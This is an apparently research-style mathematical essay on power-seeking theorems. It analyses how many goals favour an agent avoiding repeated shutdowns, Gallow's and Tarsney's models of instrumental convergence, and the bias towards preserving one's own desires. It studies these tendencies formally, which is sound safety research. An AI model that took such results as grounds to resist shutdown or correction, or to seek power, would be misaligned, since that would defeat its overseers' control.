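Chance also causes a problem for the theorem about a single decision, as Ofer pointed out in the comments on Shimi's post. The copy condition requires a relabelling of states, which can move probabilities between states but can't change them. Suppose that exiting causes immediate death with probability 0.7515746, and that no transition after continuing has that probability. Then no relabelling can produce a match, however many outcomes remain reachable after continuing. Ofer concluded that the theorems almost never apply to stochastic environments.

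He made the same point about Pac-Man. The theorem applies there because the ghosts move deterministically whenever they can kill the player. If one ghost always moved at random, dying at once would still always lead to the same game-over screen. A surviving player could not be certain of reaching any particular screen, since each screen shows where the ghosts are, so no course of action after surviving would be a copy of dying.

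*Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems* lists the assumption of determinism as already relaxed. The theorems are indeed stated for stochastic environments, but their conditions are hard to meet there. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that "irregular stochasticity" can make the required similarity hard to satisfy, and they leave "almost similar" sets of outcomes to future work.

Turner replied to Ofer with a continuity argument he had first given in *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the probability that an action is optimal should change only slightly when the available visit distributions change slightly. The theorem should therefore almost hold in an environment that almost has the right symmetry. If an action is optimal with very high probability, it must also be optimal for most members of most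 orbits. Turner called this a "quick, non-legible sketch", and in his thesis a year later he still listed continuity with respect to transition probabilities as a conjecture.

Suppose exiting leads to a lottery between two outcomes with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25, and continuing offers a choice between two separate lotteries with the same probabilities. The continue side contains two copies of the exit side, so under average reward continuing is optimal for at least 2/3 of every orbit. With uniform values, it is optimal for exactly 2/3.

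If the exit's probabilities change to 0.7515746 and 0.2484254, neither copy matches any longer. But the change moves the expected value of exiting by less than 0.0016, so it can affect only goals for which the two actions were almost equally good. Under the uniform distribution, fewer than 0.5% of goals are that close. Continuing remains optimal for about 2/3 of all goals, so Turner's sketch is right about this case.

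The guarantee for every orbit does not survive. Consider the goals that give a value of 1 to three of the six outcomes and 0 to the other three. There are 20 of them:

| Probability of the exit's likelier outcome | Exit strictly better | Tie | Continue strictly better | Continuing optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 5 | 4 | 11 | 75% |
| 0.7515746 | 8 | 0 | 12 | 60% |

Three of the four ties become preferences for exiting, and the share drops below 2/3. Such orbits are rare under a uniform distribution, so the average barely moves. Continuity therefore supports a claim about most orbits, which is weaker than the original theorem because that theorem held for every orbit.

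Small errors can also add up over a sequence. If irregular probabilities change the optimal action for at most 0.5% of goals at each decision, they change the joint fraction by at most 5 percentage points over ten decisions. Over 200 decisions, the bound grows to 100 percentage points and no longer rules anything out.

The argument also requires that visit distributions change only slightly, and a small change in a transition probability does not ensure that. Suppose an agent in C or D has a one-in-a-million chance of dying at each step. It will eventually die whatever it does, so every policy has the same long-run average reward and the average-optimal tendency disappears. For an agent with a discount rate of 0.99, almost nothing changes, since after reaching C it spends only about 0.01% of its discounted time dead. The tendency also survives under Blackwell optimality, which ranks these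 policies by the reward collected before death, and continuing throughout remains optimal for about 2/3 of goals.

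## What can be guaranteed when the overlap is unknown?

Shimi's 2021 post, *From single choice to successive choices*, concludes that combining the fractions for single decisions also requires knowing whether the exits lead to different outcomes. In a complicated environment, nobody may know this, and even when the exits do lead to different outcomes, chance or unequal weights can make the joint fraction differ from the product of the single-decision fractions. But the single-decision fractions still limit the joint fraction, because they all describe the same population of goals.

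### Bounds that need no independence

Suppose continuing is optimal at decision 1 for a share p of goals and at decision 2 for a share q. The goals that require exiting make up 1 − p of the total at decision 1 and 1 − q at decision 2. Between them they cover at most (1 − p) + (1 − q) of all goals, so continuing is optimal at both decisions for at least p + q − 1. The joint fraction also can't exceed the smaller of the two shares. Therefore

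max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ joint fraction ≤ min(p, q).

For 3/4 and 2/3, this gives a range from 5/12 to 2/3. The joint fraction is at the bottom of its range if no goal requires exiting at both decisions. It is at the top if every goal that requires exiting at one decision also requires it at the other, or if one group of exiting goals contains the other. Four of the examples already worked out fall at different places in their ranges:

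| Example | Decision 1 | Decision 2 | Lowest possible | Actual joint fraction | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate exits, no ties | 3/4 | 2/3 | 5/12 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Shared death, discount rate near 1 | 3/4 | 2/3 | 5/12 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Separate exits, values 10, 5, 5 and 0 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Lottery after continuing twice | 31/48 | 1/2 | 7/48 | 14/48 | 24/48 |

Both fractions must be shares of all goals, so in the lottery example the second is 1/2, not 14/31. They must also refer to the same population. If one describes rewards drawn uniformly and the other describes a collection of simple goals, combining them guarantees nothing about either population.

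The basic one-decision theorem guarantees only one half, and two such guarantees give a lower bound of zero. A sequence with exits to A and then B, and with C at the end, shows how this can happen:

| Goal, from best outcome to worst | Decision 1 | Decision 2 | Continue at both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, A, C | continue | exit | no |
| A, C, B | exit | continue | no |
| C, B, A | continue | continue | yes |

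If the population consists of the first two goals, half favours continuing at each decision and none favours continuing at both. With all three goals, the share is 2/3 at each decision and 1/3 for both, which is again the lowest value the bounds allow. These goals are not a complete orbit. In the orbit of all six orderings, the fractions for the two decisions are 2/3 and 1/2, and their product is the correct joint fraction, 1/3.

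Slightly larger majorities don't help much. If 51% of goals favour continuing at each of two decisions, only 2% are guaranteed to favour continuing at both. If 2/3 favour continuing at each decision, the guaranteed minimum falls to zero at the third decision. So in the example of ten shutdowns with a fraction of 2/3 each, the fractions alone show only that between 0 and 2/3 of goals favour continuing every time.

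### Many decisions with a large ratio

The bounds become useful when the fractions are close to 1. If the scaling law guarantees n/(n + 1) at each of k decisions, then at most 1/(n + 1) of an orbit requires exiting at any one of them. The joint fraction is therefore at least

1 − k/(n + 1).

With n = 100 and k = 10, that is 0.901. Suppose that each exit leads to one outcome and that 100 outcomes remain after the last decision. The exact joint fraction is then 0.909 if the exits are separate and 0.990 if they all lead to the same outcome. Not knowing about the overlap costs very little here, but it costs more as the sequence gets longer:

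| Decisions | 1 − k/101 | Product of the single bounds | Exact, separate exits | Exact, one shared exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.901 | 0.905 | 0.909 | 0.990 |
| 50 | 0.505 | 0.608 | 0.667 | 0.990 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.370 | 0.500 | 0.990 |
| 200 | none | 0.137 | 0.333 | 0.990 |

To guarantee a joint fraction of 90% over k decisions, the ratio n at each decision must be at least 10k − 1. For a thousand decisions, that is 9,999 to 1. The formula is useful despite requiring such large ratios, because it assumes only that the guarantee for each decision is correct. It therefore holds when transitions are random, when outcomes overlap partially, and at any discount rate.

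### Majorities that do not chain

The footnote in which Turner and colleagues warn against combining comparisons concerns power, but the reason for it is the same. The ordering at issue puts shutdown lowest, then a state in the left room, then one in the right room, and the simplest orbit shows how badly it can fail. Give one of the eight states a reward of 1 and the others 0. For a single goal, and in the limit of a discount rate of 1, the power of a state is just the best average reward the agent can get from there:

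| State with the reward of 1 | Shutdown | Left-room state | Right-room state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The left-room state | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Its neighbour, where the agent can't stay | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Either of two states in the right room | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Any of the other three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The left-room state has strictly more power than shutdown under two goals and strictly less under one. The goals split evenly between the right-room and left-room states, with two giving strictly more power to each. But no goal strictly ranks the right room above the left room and the left room above shutdown. If we allow ties, this ordering holds for five of the eight goals, the minimum possible given that the separate comparisons hold for seven and six.

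Suppose one quantity is larger than a second for most goals. By the limited transitivity lemma in Turner and Tadepalli's 2022 paper, this still holds if we replace the first quantity with anything at least as large for every goal, and the second with anything no larger for every goal. So a chain of comparisons can include one that holds only for most goals, provided the others hold for all goals.

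They apply the lemma to the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the agent starts in a locked room. Their theorem compares the final screens that can appear only if the agent has left the room with those that can appear if it stayed. Whatever the goal, the chance of leaving is at least the chance of ending on a screen of the first kind, and the chance of staying is at most the chance of ending on one of the second kind. The lemma therefore turns the theorem's result about screens into a result about leaving.

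The lemma does not cover the usual case, in which several links in a sequence of decisions hold only for most goals. A commenter on the announcement of the 2022 paper showed that such links can form a cycle, as in Condorcet's paradox in voting theory, with each of three alternatives beating the next for two thirds of an orbit. The three goals in the table of A, B and C also produce a cycle, since two rank C above B, two rank B above A, and two rank A above C. Continuing is therefore better for two thirds of the goals at each decision, yet for two thirds of them the first exit is better than ending up with C.

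### Asking about the whole course at once

We have to combine fractions only because we split the sequence into decisions. Turner and colleagues define a quantity, optimality probability, that makes the split unnecessary. The optimality probability of a set of visit distributions available from the start state is the probability, over goals, that at least one of them belongs to an optimal policy. If the set contains every course that continues at all the decisions, its optimality probability is the joint fraction.

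The fraction for a single action is a special case, because the paper proves that the probability that an action is optimal equals the optimality probability of the set of all courses that take it. But the definition also allows sets whose members have little in common. One example set contains both the course that shuts down at once and the course that goes to a particular state in the right room and stays there.

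In the shared-death example, an agent with a discount rate near 1 has four courses, which divide the 24 orders of rewards among them:

| Course | Orders for which it is optimal |
|---|---|
| Exit at decision 1 | 6 |
| Continue, then exit | 2 |
| Continue twice, then C | 8 |
| Continue twice, then D | 8 |

The joint fraction is (8 + 8)/24, or 2/3. When there are no ties, we can add the shares of complete courses without assuming independence. The number of courses also stays manageable, since a sequence of k exits to single outcomes adds only k courses to those that continue throughout.

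Counting like this requires the exact rewards or their distribution. For average-optimal agents, Theorem 6.13 gives a result from the structure of the environment alone. It compares two sets of outcomes that the agent can reach from the start, and it has two conditions:

1. The larger set contains a copy of the smaller one, in the same sense as before.
2. No outcome in either set shares a state with an outcome outside both sets. Outcomes that are never uniquely best for any goal don't count.

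For most goals in every orbit, the larger set then contains a best outcome at least as often as the smaller one. The paper calls the second condition orthogonality because vectors that record the long-run share of time in each state have a dot product of zero when they have no state in common. The condition ensures that the relabelling that moves rewards from the smaller set to the larger one doesn't change the value of some third outcome.

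An example with only the left room and shutdown shows why the theorem needs this condition. The agent can shut down, stay in one state of the left room, or alternate between that state and its neighbour. Shutting down and staying are one outcome each, so each is a copy of the other, and without the condition the theorem would imply that they are best for equally many goals. With independent uniform rewards, shutting down is best for 5/12 of goals, staying for 4/12 and alternating for 3/12. Alternating uses the same state as staying and is better for some goals, whereas shutdown has no such neighbour. If staying and alternating are instead grouped in the larger set, no outcome remains outside the comparison, so the condition holds. The larger set is then best for 7/12 of goals and shutdown for 5/12, which is the direction the theorem predicts.

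### A better guarantee for sequences

For a sequence, one set can contain all the outcomes that remain after the last decision, and the second can contain every other outcome that the exits lead to. Together the two sets include every outcome, so orthogonality holds. Turner and Tadepalli later proved a version of Theorem 6.13 with n copies, which gives n/(n + 1) for the whole sequence in one step.

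With 100 final outcomes and ten separate exits, the set of final outcomes contains ten copies of the set of exits, so continuing throughout is optimal for at least 10/11 of every orbit. This bound matches the exact value given earlier, 0.909. If the exits all lead to one outcome, there are 100 copies and the bound is 100/101, which is also exact.

This approach helps even when nobody knows which exits share an outcome. Ten exits with one outcome each lead to at most ten different outcomes, so 10/11 is guaranteed whatever the overlap. In general, let N be the number of final states still reachable at the end, and m the number of final states the exits lead to, counting repeats. An average-optimal agent in a deterministic environment then continues throughout for at least N/(N + m) of the goals in every orbit. Any overlap makes the true fraction higher.

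For 100 exits this guarantees 50%, whereas adding up the failures at single decisions guaranteed only 1%. With 1,000 exits it still guarantees 9%. The improvement comes from using the outcomes themselves and their symmetry. If we know only the per-decision fractions, or if the outcomes are lotteries, we have to use the earlier guarantee of 1 − k/(n + 1).

Theorem 6.13 applies only to average reward. For other discount rates, a lemma in the paper's appendix covers a later decision as seen from the start state. It requires a copy that also matches the delays, and the agent must be able to reach the states beyond that decision only by passing through it. Separate exits can satisfy this, but the shared-death example can't, because the agent can reach death without arriving at decision 2.

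### Staying in a state and entering it

Corollary 6.14 is the case of Theorem 6.13 in which the smaller set contains a single state where the agent could stay forever and the larger set contains every other outcome. The proof swaps that state's reward with the reward of any other state where the agent could stay forever, so it needs at least one such alternative. With two or more alternatives, the reverse claim is false. The 2022 version also gives a minimum fraction. The full two-room environment has three such states besides shutdown, so avoiding shutdown is average-optimal for at least 3/4 of every orbit.

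The corollary concerns where the agent stays, not which states it enters. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot that can idle in the centre of a room. For most goals, the robot will not stay there forever, but it may well cross the centre on its way to somewhere else. Entering and staying are equivalent only for a final state, such as shutdown.

A result about outcomes therefore gives a result about actions only in some environments. The paper describes a fork where two actions lead to sets of outcomes that don't overlap, so the agent's best outcome determines which action it must take. The same reasoning applies to a whole sequence if no exit leads to any outcome still reachable after the last decision. An agent whose best outcome is one of those must then continue at every decision. If an exit also leads to one of them, the agent could reach that outcome by exiting.

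A Pac-Man player's choice near a single ghost satisfies the condition. In the paper's illustration, going left kills the player and leads to one game-over screen, while other directions lead to thousands of outcomes that going left rules out. Corollary 6.14 implies that for most goals the player should not go left.

This is much weaker than showing that the player should stay alive, because deaths at different times count as different outcomes, and the thousands of alternatives can include many later deaths. Showing that most goals favour never dying would require comparing all the game-over screens with all the ways of surviving indefinitely, which the paper does not do. The bound for many decisions does cover a limited number of ghosts. If at least 5,000 other final states are available at each of 50 ghosts, avoiding all 50 deaths is average-optimal for at least 99% of every orbit, though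 many of those goals may still favour dying at the 51st ghost.

### When keeping more outcomes is a detour

The fork condition also explains the environment in which the action that leads to more power is optimal for fewer goals. The paper's figures fit a simple layout. Three places lie in a row, the agent can stay in any of them, and it can move only forward. From the start it can go to the first place or directly to the second:

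| | Go to the first place | Go to the second place |
|---|---|---|
| Places where the agent can end up | 3 | 2 |
| Power of the next state | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| Share of goals, average reward | 1 | 2/3 |
| Share of goals, discount rate near 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

An average-optimal agent can always go to the first place without loss, because everything stays reachable from there. A discounting agent, however patient, does better to skip the first place if the best one is further along, because the detour delays reaching it.

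Theorem 6.13 holds in this environment. The second and third places together form the larger set, and two thirds of goals have their best outcome there. But both actions lead to those places, so the theorem doesn't determine which action the agent takes. An observer who inferred that agents tend to choose the action with more outcomes would be wrong for two thirds of goals when the discount rate is near 1.

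Looking only at endings also leaves out timing. In the shared-death example, Theorem 6.13 can't distinguish an agent that accepts the first shutdown from one that waits for the second, although their visit distributions differ. With a discount rate near 1, three quarters of the goals that favour death favour the first shutdown and one quarter favour the second. The difference matters to anyone who needs the first shutdown to work.

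## Does it matter whether the agent chooses step by step or picks a whole plan?

Fractions for single decisions describe an agent that chooses one step at a time, while fractions for complete courses describe an agent that compares all the courses at the start and follows the best. If these two agents behaved differently, we would need to know which kind we had to predict its sequence of decisions.

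### Decision trees

Decision theorists draw a sequence of decisions as a tree. At a choice node the agent picks a branch, at a chance node each branch has a fixed probability, and every path ends in an outcome. A plan is a choice of branch at each choice node the agent might reach. Each plan produces a lottery, which assigns a probability to each outcome.

Suppose an agent can take outcome A for certain or toss a fair coin. After heads it chooses between B and C, and after tails between D and E. A, B, C, D and E are worth 7, 9, 2, 1 and 6 respectively.

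*Subtree perfectness, backward induction, and normal-extensive form equivalence* (2011) describes two standard ways to solve such a tree. Backward induction starts at the last choice nodes, replaces each with the expected utility of its best branch, and works back to the start. Here the agent would choose B after heads and E after tails, so the toss is worth (9 + 6)/2 = 7.5, and the agent should toss. The other method lists every plan and picks the best:

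| Plan | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Take A | 7 |
| Toss, then B or D | 5 |
| Toss, then B or E | 7.5 |
| Toss, then C or D | 1.5 |
| Toss, then C or E | 4 |

The methods agree because the value of a plan that tosses is half the value of its choice after heads plus half the value of its choice after tails. The agent can make these two choices separately, so the sum is highest when each part is highest. The same argument works for any finite tree under three conditions:

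1. The agent maximises expected utility.
2. Its utilities stay the same throughout.
3. The probabilities in the tree do not depend on what the agent decides.

*Identifying subtree perfectness in decision trees* (2012) studies when the solution of part of a tree matches the solution of the whole. It assumes act-state independence, which is similar to the third condition.

### Resolute and sophisticated choosers

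A resolute chooser adopts the best plan at the start and keeps to it, even if it would later prefer something else. A sophisticated chooser predicts what it will want at later nodes and chooses its present action accordingly. Under the three conditions they act alike, apart from ties, because the resolute chooser never wants to abandon its plan and the sophisticated chooser correctly predicts that it will carry out the rest of the best plan. The joint fraction is therefore the same for both.

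Choosing step by step and picking a whole plan can lead to different actions if one of the conditions fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* discusses Ulysses, who wants to hear the sirens and then sail home but knows their song will change what he wants. A naive Ulysses sails unbound, assuming he can follow any path, and never gets home. A sophisticated Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast. If being resolute means keeping to a plan whatever one comes to want, a resolute Ulysses sails unbound and still goes home. *Decision Theory* uses a narrower notion of resolute choice, which doesn't apply once someone's attitudes have changed.

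The first condition fails for an agent that gives special weight to certainty. Suppose an agent values a lottery at its expected value, minus 2 if there is any chance of getting nothing. A coin toss gives it nothing on heads. On tails, it can take 4 for certain or toss again for 10 or nothing. Before the first toss, planning to take the 4 is worth 2 − 2 = 0 and planning to toss again is worth 2.5 − 2 = 0.5. After tails, taking the 4 is worth 4 and tossing again is worth 5 − 2 = 3. The resolute chooser tosses again, while the sophisticated chooser knows that it will take the 4. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a theorem by the economist Peter Hammond that only a fully Bayesian agent, which maximises expected utility and updates its beliefs by the standard rule, can plan to follow any path it judges best at the start.

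An example in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, breaks the third condition. An agent called Sia wants only paperclips, and she chooses whichever action she would be most glad to learn she had chosen. Yesterday an infallible predictor gave her 100 paperclips if it foresaw that she would hand over one at stage 2. At stage 1 she can give up 90 paperclips to avoid hearing the prediction. If she hears it, handing over a paperclip can only leave her with one fewer, so she will refuse, and the predictor will have foreseen this and given her nothing. If she does not hear it, handing one over is a sign that she has the 100, so she will do it. A sophisticated Sia therefore gives up the 90 and ends with 9 paperclips. A resolute Sia keeps the 90, hands over the one as planned, and ends with 99.

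The agents in the theorems about optimal policies satisfy all three conditions, so it does not matter whether they choose step by step or pick a whole plan.

### Gallow's random desires

Gallow's main question is what Sia would tend to do if we knew nothing about her desires. He represents them by a number for each way the whole world might go, and makes three assumptions about the probabilities of those numbers:

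- The expected value is the same for every world.
- Values are as likely to be a given amount above that expectation as below it.
- The value of one world gives no information about the value of any other.

These assumptions differ from exchangeability, which allows values to be correlated or skewed. Gallow rules out correlation and skew, but he allows the values of some worlds to vary more than those of others.

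According to his Proposition 3, for any two acts in a one-off decision, Sia is as likely to prefer the first to the second as the reverse, whatever their possible results. This is because any set of desires can be changed into an equally probable set by reflecting each value about the common expectation, so that a value 3 above it becomes a value 3 below it. The reflected desires reverse the preference between the two acts.

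With three or more acts, some can be more likely than others to be the best, even if either act in every pair is equally likely to be the better one. Gallow proves that if the values are independent draws from one normal distribution, an act is more likely to be best the less it leaves to chance. He measures how little an act leaves to chance by the square root of the sum of its squared probabilities, which is 1 for a certain result and 0.71 for a fair coin toss between two results. Acts that leave less to chance are favored because, as in the earlier lottery examples, an average of several values is rarely extreme.

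Suppose Sia can choose a certain result or either of two fair coin tosses, and these three acts have no possible results in common. Any one of them beats any other half of the time, but the certain result is the best of the three 36.6% of the time and each toss 31.7%. According to Gallow, each of n acts with no possible results in common is best with probability at least 1/2^(n−1), which is 25% for three acts.

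Gallow finds that in sequences of decisions, Sia is biased towards acts that allow more choices later. Suppose Sia can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. A resolute Sia picks a whole plan at the start, and only one plan takes the first prize while all the others wait. A sophisticated Sia chooses step by step and takes the first prize only if it beats the best of all the later ones. The two must behave identically in this game because Sia's desires stay fixed and there is no predictor, although Gallow says there is no reason to expect the bias to be equally large in the two cases. With ten prizes whose values come from one distribution, both wait on the first day with probability 9/10.

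The same comparison explains the third bias he describes, towards keeping one's present desires. Suppose Sia can either keep her desires and then choose between a and b, or adopt new desires that will make her choose a. Keeping her desires lets her pick the better of two results, while changing them leaves her with only one, even if she cares directly about whether her desires change. If the three values are independent draws from one distribution, she keeps her desires with probability 2/3.

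### A million edits

A commenter on the forum where Gallow posted his draft *Instrumental Convergence?* objected with an example. In it, an agent edits a list of numbers describing the world over a million time steps, and can acquire technology that makes its later edits more powerful. The commenter expected most goals to favour acquiring the technology early. Gallow replied that two biases work in opposite directions. More plans begin by acquiring the technology, but those plans also leave more to chance, and he did not know which bias would be stronger.

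The commenter then compared a plan of a million small edits with a plan of one improvement in technology followed by 999,999 larger edits. By Proposition 3, Sia is equally likely to prefer either plan. But instrumental convergence is about how many goals have a best plan that begins with the improvement, and we can't infer that from this comparison. The commenter also suggested removing chance from the environment and keeping the number of actions the same, so that neither of Gallow's biases would apply.

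The objection is right about what Proposition 3 leaves open. In the coin example, A beats each of the four coin-tossing plans on half of the goals, but it beats all four at once on fewer than half.

Whether the improvement is optimal for most goals depends on how those goals assign value to similar results. Suppose an agent starts at position 0 on a line and has three steps. It can move one place left or right at each step, or use the first step to make an improvement that lets it move ten places left or right at each of the other two. Without the improvement, it can finish at −3, −1, 1 or 3. With it, the agent can finish at −20, 0 or 20. If the value of each position is independent of the others, the improvement is optimal for only 3/7 of goals. If every goal is to finish as far left or as far right as possible, the improvement is optimal for all of them.

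Other commenters criticised Gallow's third assumption because we would expect similar worlds to have similar values. Gallow had defended his distribution as the most natural one he could find, and asked what should replace it. The example on the line suggests that we can't give a general answer about technology until someone settles that question.

### Counting plans

We can use the tree with the coin to measure Gallow's two competing biases. There are five plans, and four of them involve tossing the coin. If every plan were equally likely to be best, tossing would be optimal for 4/5 of goals.

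Suppose instead that the five outcomes have independent values, uniform between 0 and 1. The better of two uniform draws averages 2/3, so the toss is worth 2/3 on average. A is also uniform, so it is worth less than the toss with probability 2/3, not 4/5.

Normally distributed values show where the difference comes from:

| Assumption | Share of goals that favour tossing |
|---|---|
| All five plans are equally likely to be best | 80.0% |
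| Each toss plan is a lottery over two outcomes of its own | 74.2% |
| The toss plans share outcomes, as in the tree | 68.6% |

The first fall, from 80.0% to 74.2%, comes from Gallow's bias against leaving things to chance. The second comes from overlap between the plans. The plan with B and D and the plan with B and E, for example, both do badly if B is worth little, so four overlapping plans give the agent fewer separate chances of a high value than four unrelated ones. Tossing is still favoured in this tree, but by less than the number of plans suggests.

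With more chance branches, counting plans becomes much more misleading. Suppose a ten-sided die, instead of a coin, picks one of ten choices, each between two new outcomes. There are now 2¹⁰ = 1,024 plans that roll the die and one that takes A, so counting plans gives rolling a 99.9% share. With uniform values the correct share is still 2/3, because the average value of the roll is still 2/3.

Counting plans does give the right answer for some goals. If the five outcomes are worth 100, 3, 2, 1 and 0 in some order, a 50% chance of getting the 100 is worth more than any other outcome for certain. Tossing is then optimal unless A has the 100, so it is optimal in 4/5 of the orbit. If the values are 10, 9, 7, 1 and 0, the share falls to 8/15. The share ranges from 8/15 to 4/5 across all orbits without ties, so tossing is optimal in a majority of cases in each.

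In one of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe course, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Gallow assumes that a resolute Sia is equally likely to choose any plan. More plans begin with playing than with the safe course, so she will probably play. Gallow adds that a sophisticated Sia would also tend to play, but less strongly.

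That difference comes from the assumption about plans, not from being resolute. With at most two rounds, two of the three plans begin by playing. If each possible ending has an independent, normally distributed value, 64% of goals favour playing for both kinds of chooser. If goals distinguish only between life and death, the figure is 50%.

Gallow's broader conclusion still holds after this correction. An act that makes further choices possible need not make them likely, so a bias towards such acts is not a bias towards staying alive. Thorstad uses the same distinction to argue that an agent that keeps its choices open need not try to disempower humanity. He also repeats Gallow's point that an agent might have fewer choices in a world without people, because it would have fewer agents to interact with.

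### Tarsney's measures of power

Tarsney compares the lotteries that plans make available instead of counting the plans. In his framework, each action leads to a subtree, the part of the tree that follows it. An agent with fixed utilities ranks subtrees by the best expected utility available in each, regardless of its past choices and the rest of the tree. Besides the symmetry and nonzero probabilities described earlier, Tarsney assumes that the agent almost certainly does not value all outcomes equally and that it settles ties at random.

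He then defines three strengths of instrumental convergence. A way of ranking subtrees is weakly convergent if, given any two subtrees, a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked one as the other. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher-ranked one, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1. Each condition must hold for every distribution that meets his assumptions.

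Power, for Tarsney, is access to a wider range of lotteries, which he makes precise in four ways:

| The more powerful subtree offers | Strongest convergence |
|---|---|
| Every lottery in the other subtree, and more | strict |
| Every lottery in the other subtree, with room to change the probabilities in every direction | absolute |
| A relabelled copy of every lottery in the other subtree, and more | weak |
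| A relabelled copy of every lottery in the other subtree, with room to change the probabilities in every direction | strict |

The third ranking resembles the copy condition of Turner and colleagues. Tarsney uses an example to show why it is only weakly convergent. One action gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). The other lets the agent choose between two lotteries over the same outcomes, with probabilities (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). The first of these is a relabelled copy of the original lottery, and the second is an extra option. But the extra option helps only agents that already prefer outcome 2 to outcome 1, so half of all agents still choose the first action.

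Absolute convergence is especially useful for sequences. Suppose every exit leads to the same lottery over ten equally likely outcomes, while an agent that continues to the end can pick any of the ten. Every agent that does not value all ten equally then continues at every decision, so the joint fraction is 1 however many decisions there are. This would not hold if an exit led with certainty to an outcome of its own.

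Even a small risk at each decision can break the guarantee in a long sequence. Suppose each continuation carries a 1% risk of a breakdown worth 0 under every goal. Over eleven decisions, the chance of avoiding a breakdown is 0.99¹¹, or 89.5%. Under a goal where one outcome is worth 1 and the other nine are worth 0, the agent should still continue, since an exit is worth only 0.1. But under a goal where nine outcomes are worth 1 and the tenth is worth 0, an exit is worth 0.9, so the agent should leave at once. Tarsney expects his results to be most predictive for agents that can get near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty, and less predictive in a world where seeking power is risky and requires sacrifices.

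### Subtrees that no measure can rank

The coin example shows that these four rankings do not cover every tendency. The toss never offers a certain outcome, so it contains no relabelled copy of A, and none of the four ranks the two actions. Yet the toss is better under most goals. Tarsney notes that one could find somewhat broader rankings that are still strictly convergent.

He also proves that no such ranking can cover every pair of subtrees. Suppose there are n outcomes. In one subtree, the agent can eliminate an outcome of its choice and get each of the others with equal probability. In the other, it can boost an outcome of its choice, which then has probability 3/(n + 2), while each of the others has 1/(n + 2). For ten outcomes, the best expected utilities are:

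| Goal | Eliminate one outcome | Boost one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| One outcome is worth 0 and the rest 1 | 1 | 11/12 |
| One outcome is worth 1 and the rest 0 | 1/9 | 1/4 |

An agent that is easy to please wants to avoid the worst outcome, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the best outcome. Permuting the values doesn't change these preferences, so eliminating is better for every goal in the first agent's orbit and boosting is better for every goal in the second's. A population made up almost entirely of goals close to one type can still meet all of Tarsney's assumptions. Whichever subtree a complete ranking put higher, the other would be better for almost all goals in some permitted population. Ranking the two subtrees as equal would also fail, because neither population is evenly divided.

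One such decision can make a whole sequence unpredictable. Suppose an agent faces ten decisions, and in any permitted population at least 99% of goals favour continuing at each of the first nine. At the tenth, continuing means eliminating an outcome and exiting means boosting one. The fraction of goals that favour continuing at all ten is at least about 91% among agents that are easy to please, but close to zero among agents that are hard to please.

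To predict such a sequence, we need to know how the values are distributed. Tarsney points out that if they are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, we can calculate the probability of any sequence of choices. With three outcomes, an agent prefers boosting when the gap between its best and middle outcomes is more than twice the gap between its middle and worst. Under this distribution, that is true for one third of goals, and the other two thirds favour eliminating.

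## Can a block of decisions be treated as one decision?

The number of decisions in a sequence depends on how finely one divides the agent's behaviour. Leaving a building can count as one decision, as a choice at each door, or as hundreds of steps. If a stretch of behaviour can be treated as a single action, the sequence contains fewer decisions, so guarantees that weaken with each extra decision become more useful.

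### Actions that last several steps

The usual framework for this in reinforcement learning comes from Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*. They define an option as a course of action with three parts:

- an initiation set, which contains the states where the option may start
- a policy, which chooses the actions while the option is running
- a termination condition, which gives the probability of stopping in each state.

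In one example, an option for opening a door can start only where there is a door. Its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the option stops when the door is open. A single action is an option that always stops after one step.

To plan with an option, an agent needs a model of its effects. For an option that starts in state s and runs for k steps, where k may be random, the model has two parts:

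R(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(k−1)rₖ]

P(s, s′) = the sum over k of γ^k × Pr(the option stops in s′ after k steps)

R is the expected discounted reward while the option runs. P combines the probability of stopping in each state with a discount for how long the option takes, so its entries for a given s add up to less than 1 when γ is below 1.

Suppose the agent runs option a and then option b, and b can start wherever a stops. The definitions imply that

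P_ab = P_a × P_b and R_ab = R_a + P_a × R_b.

The products are matrix products, so each entry of P_ab sums over the states where a might stop. The rewards from b get a lower weight because they arrive later.

For example, let γ be 0.9, let a always take two steps to reach a certain state, and let b always take three steps from there. The entries are 0.9² = 0.81 and 0.9³ = 0.729, and their product is 0.9⁵, or about 0.590. If each step earns a reward of 1, a is worth 1.9 and b is worth 2.71, so a followed by b is worth 1.9 + 0.81 × 2.71, or about 4.095.

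If a can stop in more than one state, the contributions from those states are added. Suppose a stops in state u after two steps with probability 0.8 and in state v after three steps with probability 0.2, and b reaches the goal in three steps from u and in one step from v. The entry for the goal is then 0.8 × 0.81 × 0.729 + 0.2 × 0.729 × 0.9 = 0.604.

Sutton and colleagues tested planning with options on a grid of four rooms joined by hallways. Each move went in the intended direction only two times in three. When the planner used single moves, accurate values spread from the goal by one cell per round of calculation. With options that led to a hallway, the values were accurate everywhere after two rounds. But when the goal was in the middle of a room, the hallway options alone could never completely solve the task. A count of goals based only on those options would be wrong for every such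 goal.

### Effects multiply, but shares of goals may not

The rule for P gives the effect of fixed behaviour, and it holds whether or not that behaviour is optimal for any goal. It therefore differs from the product rule for per-decision fractions, although the two look similar.

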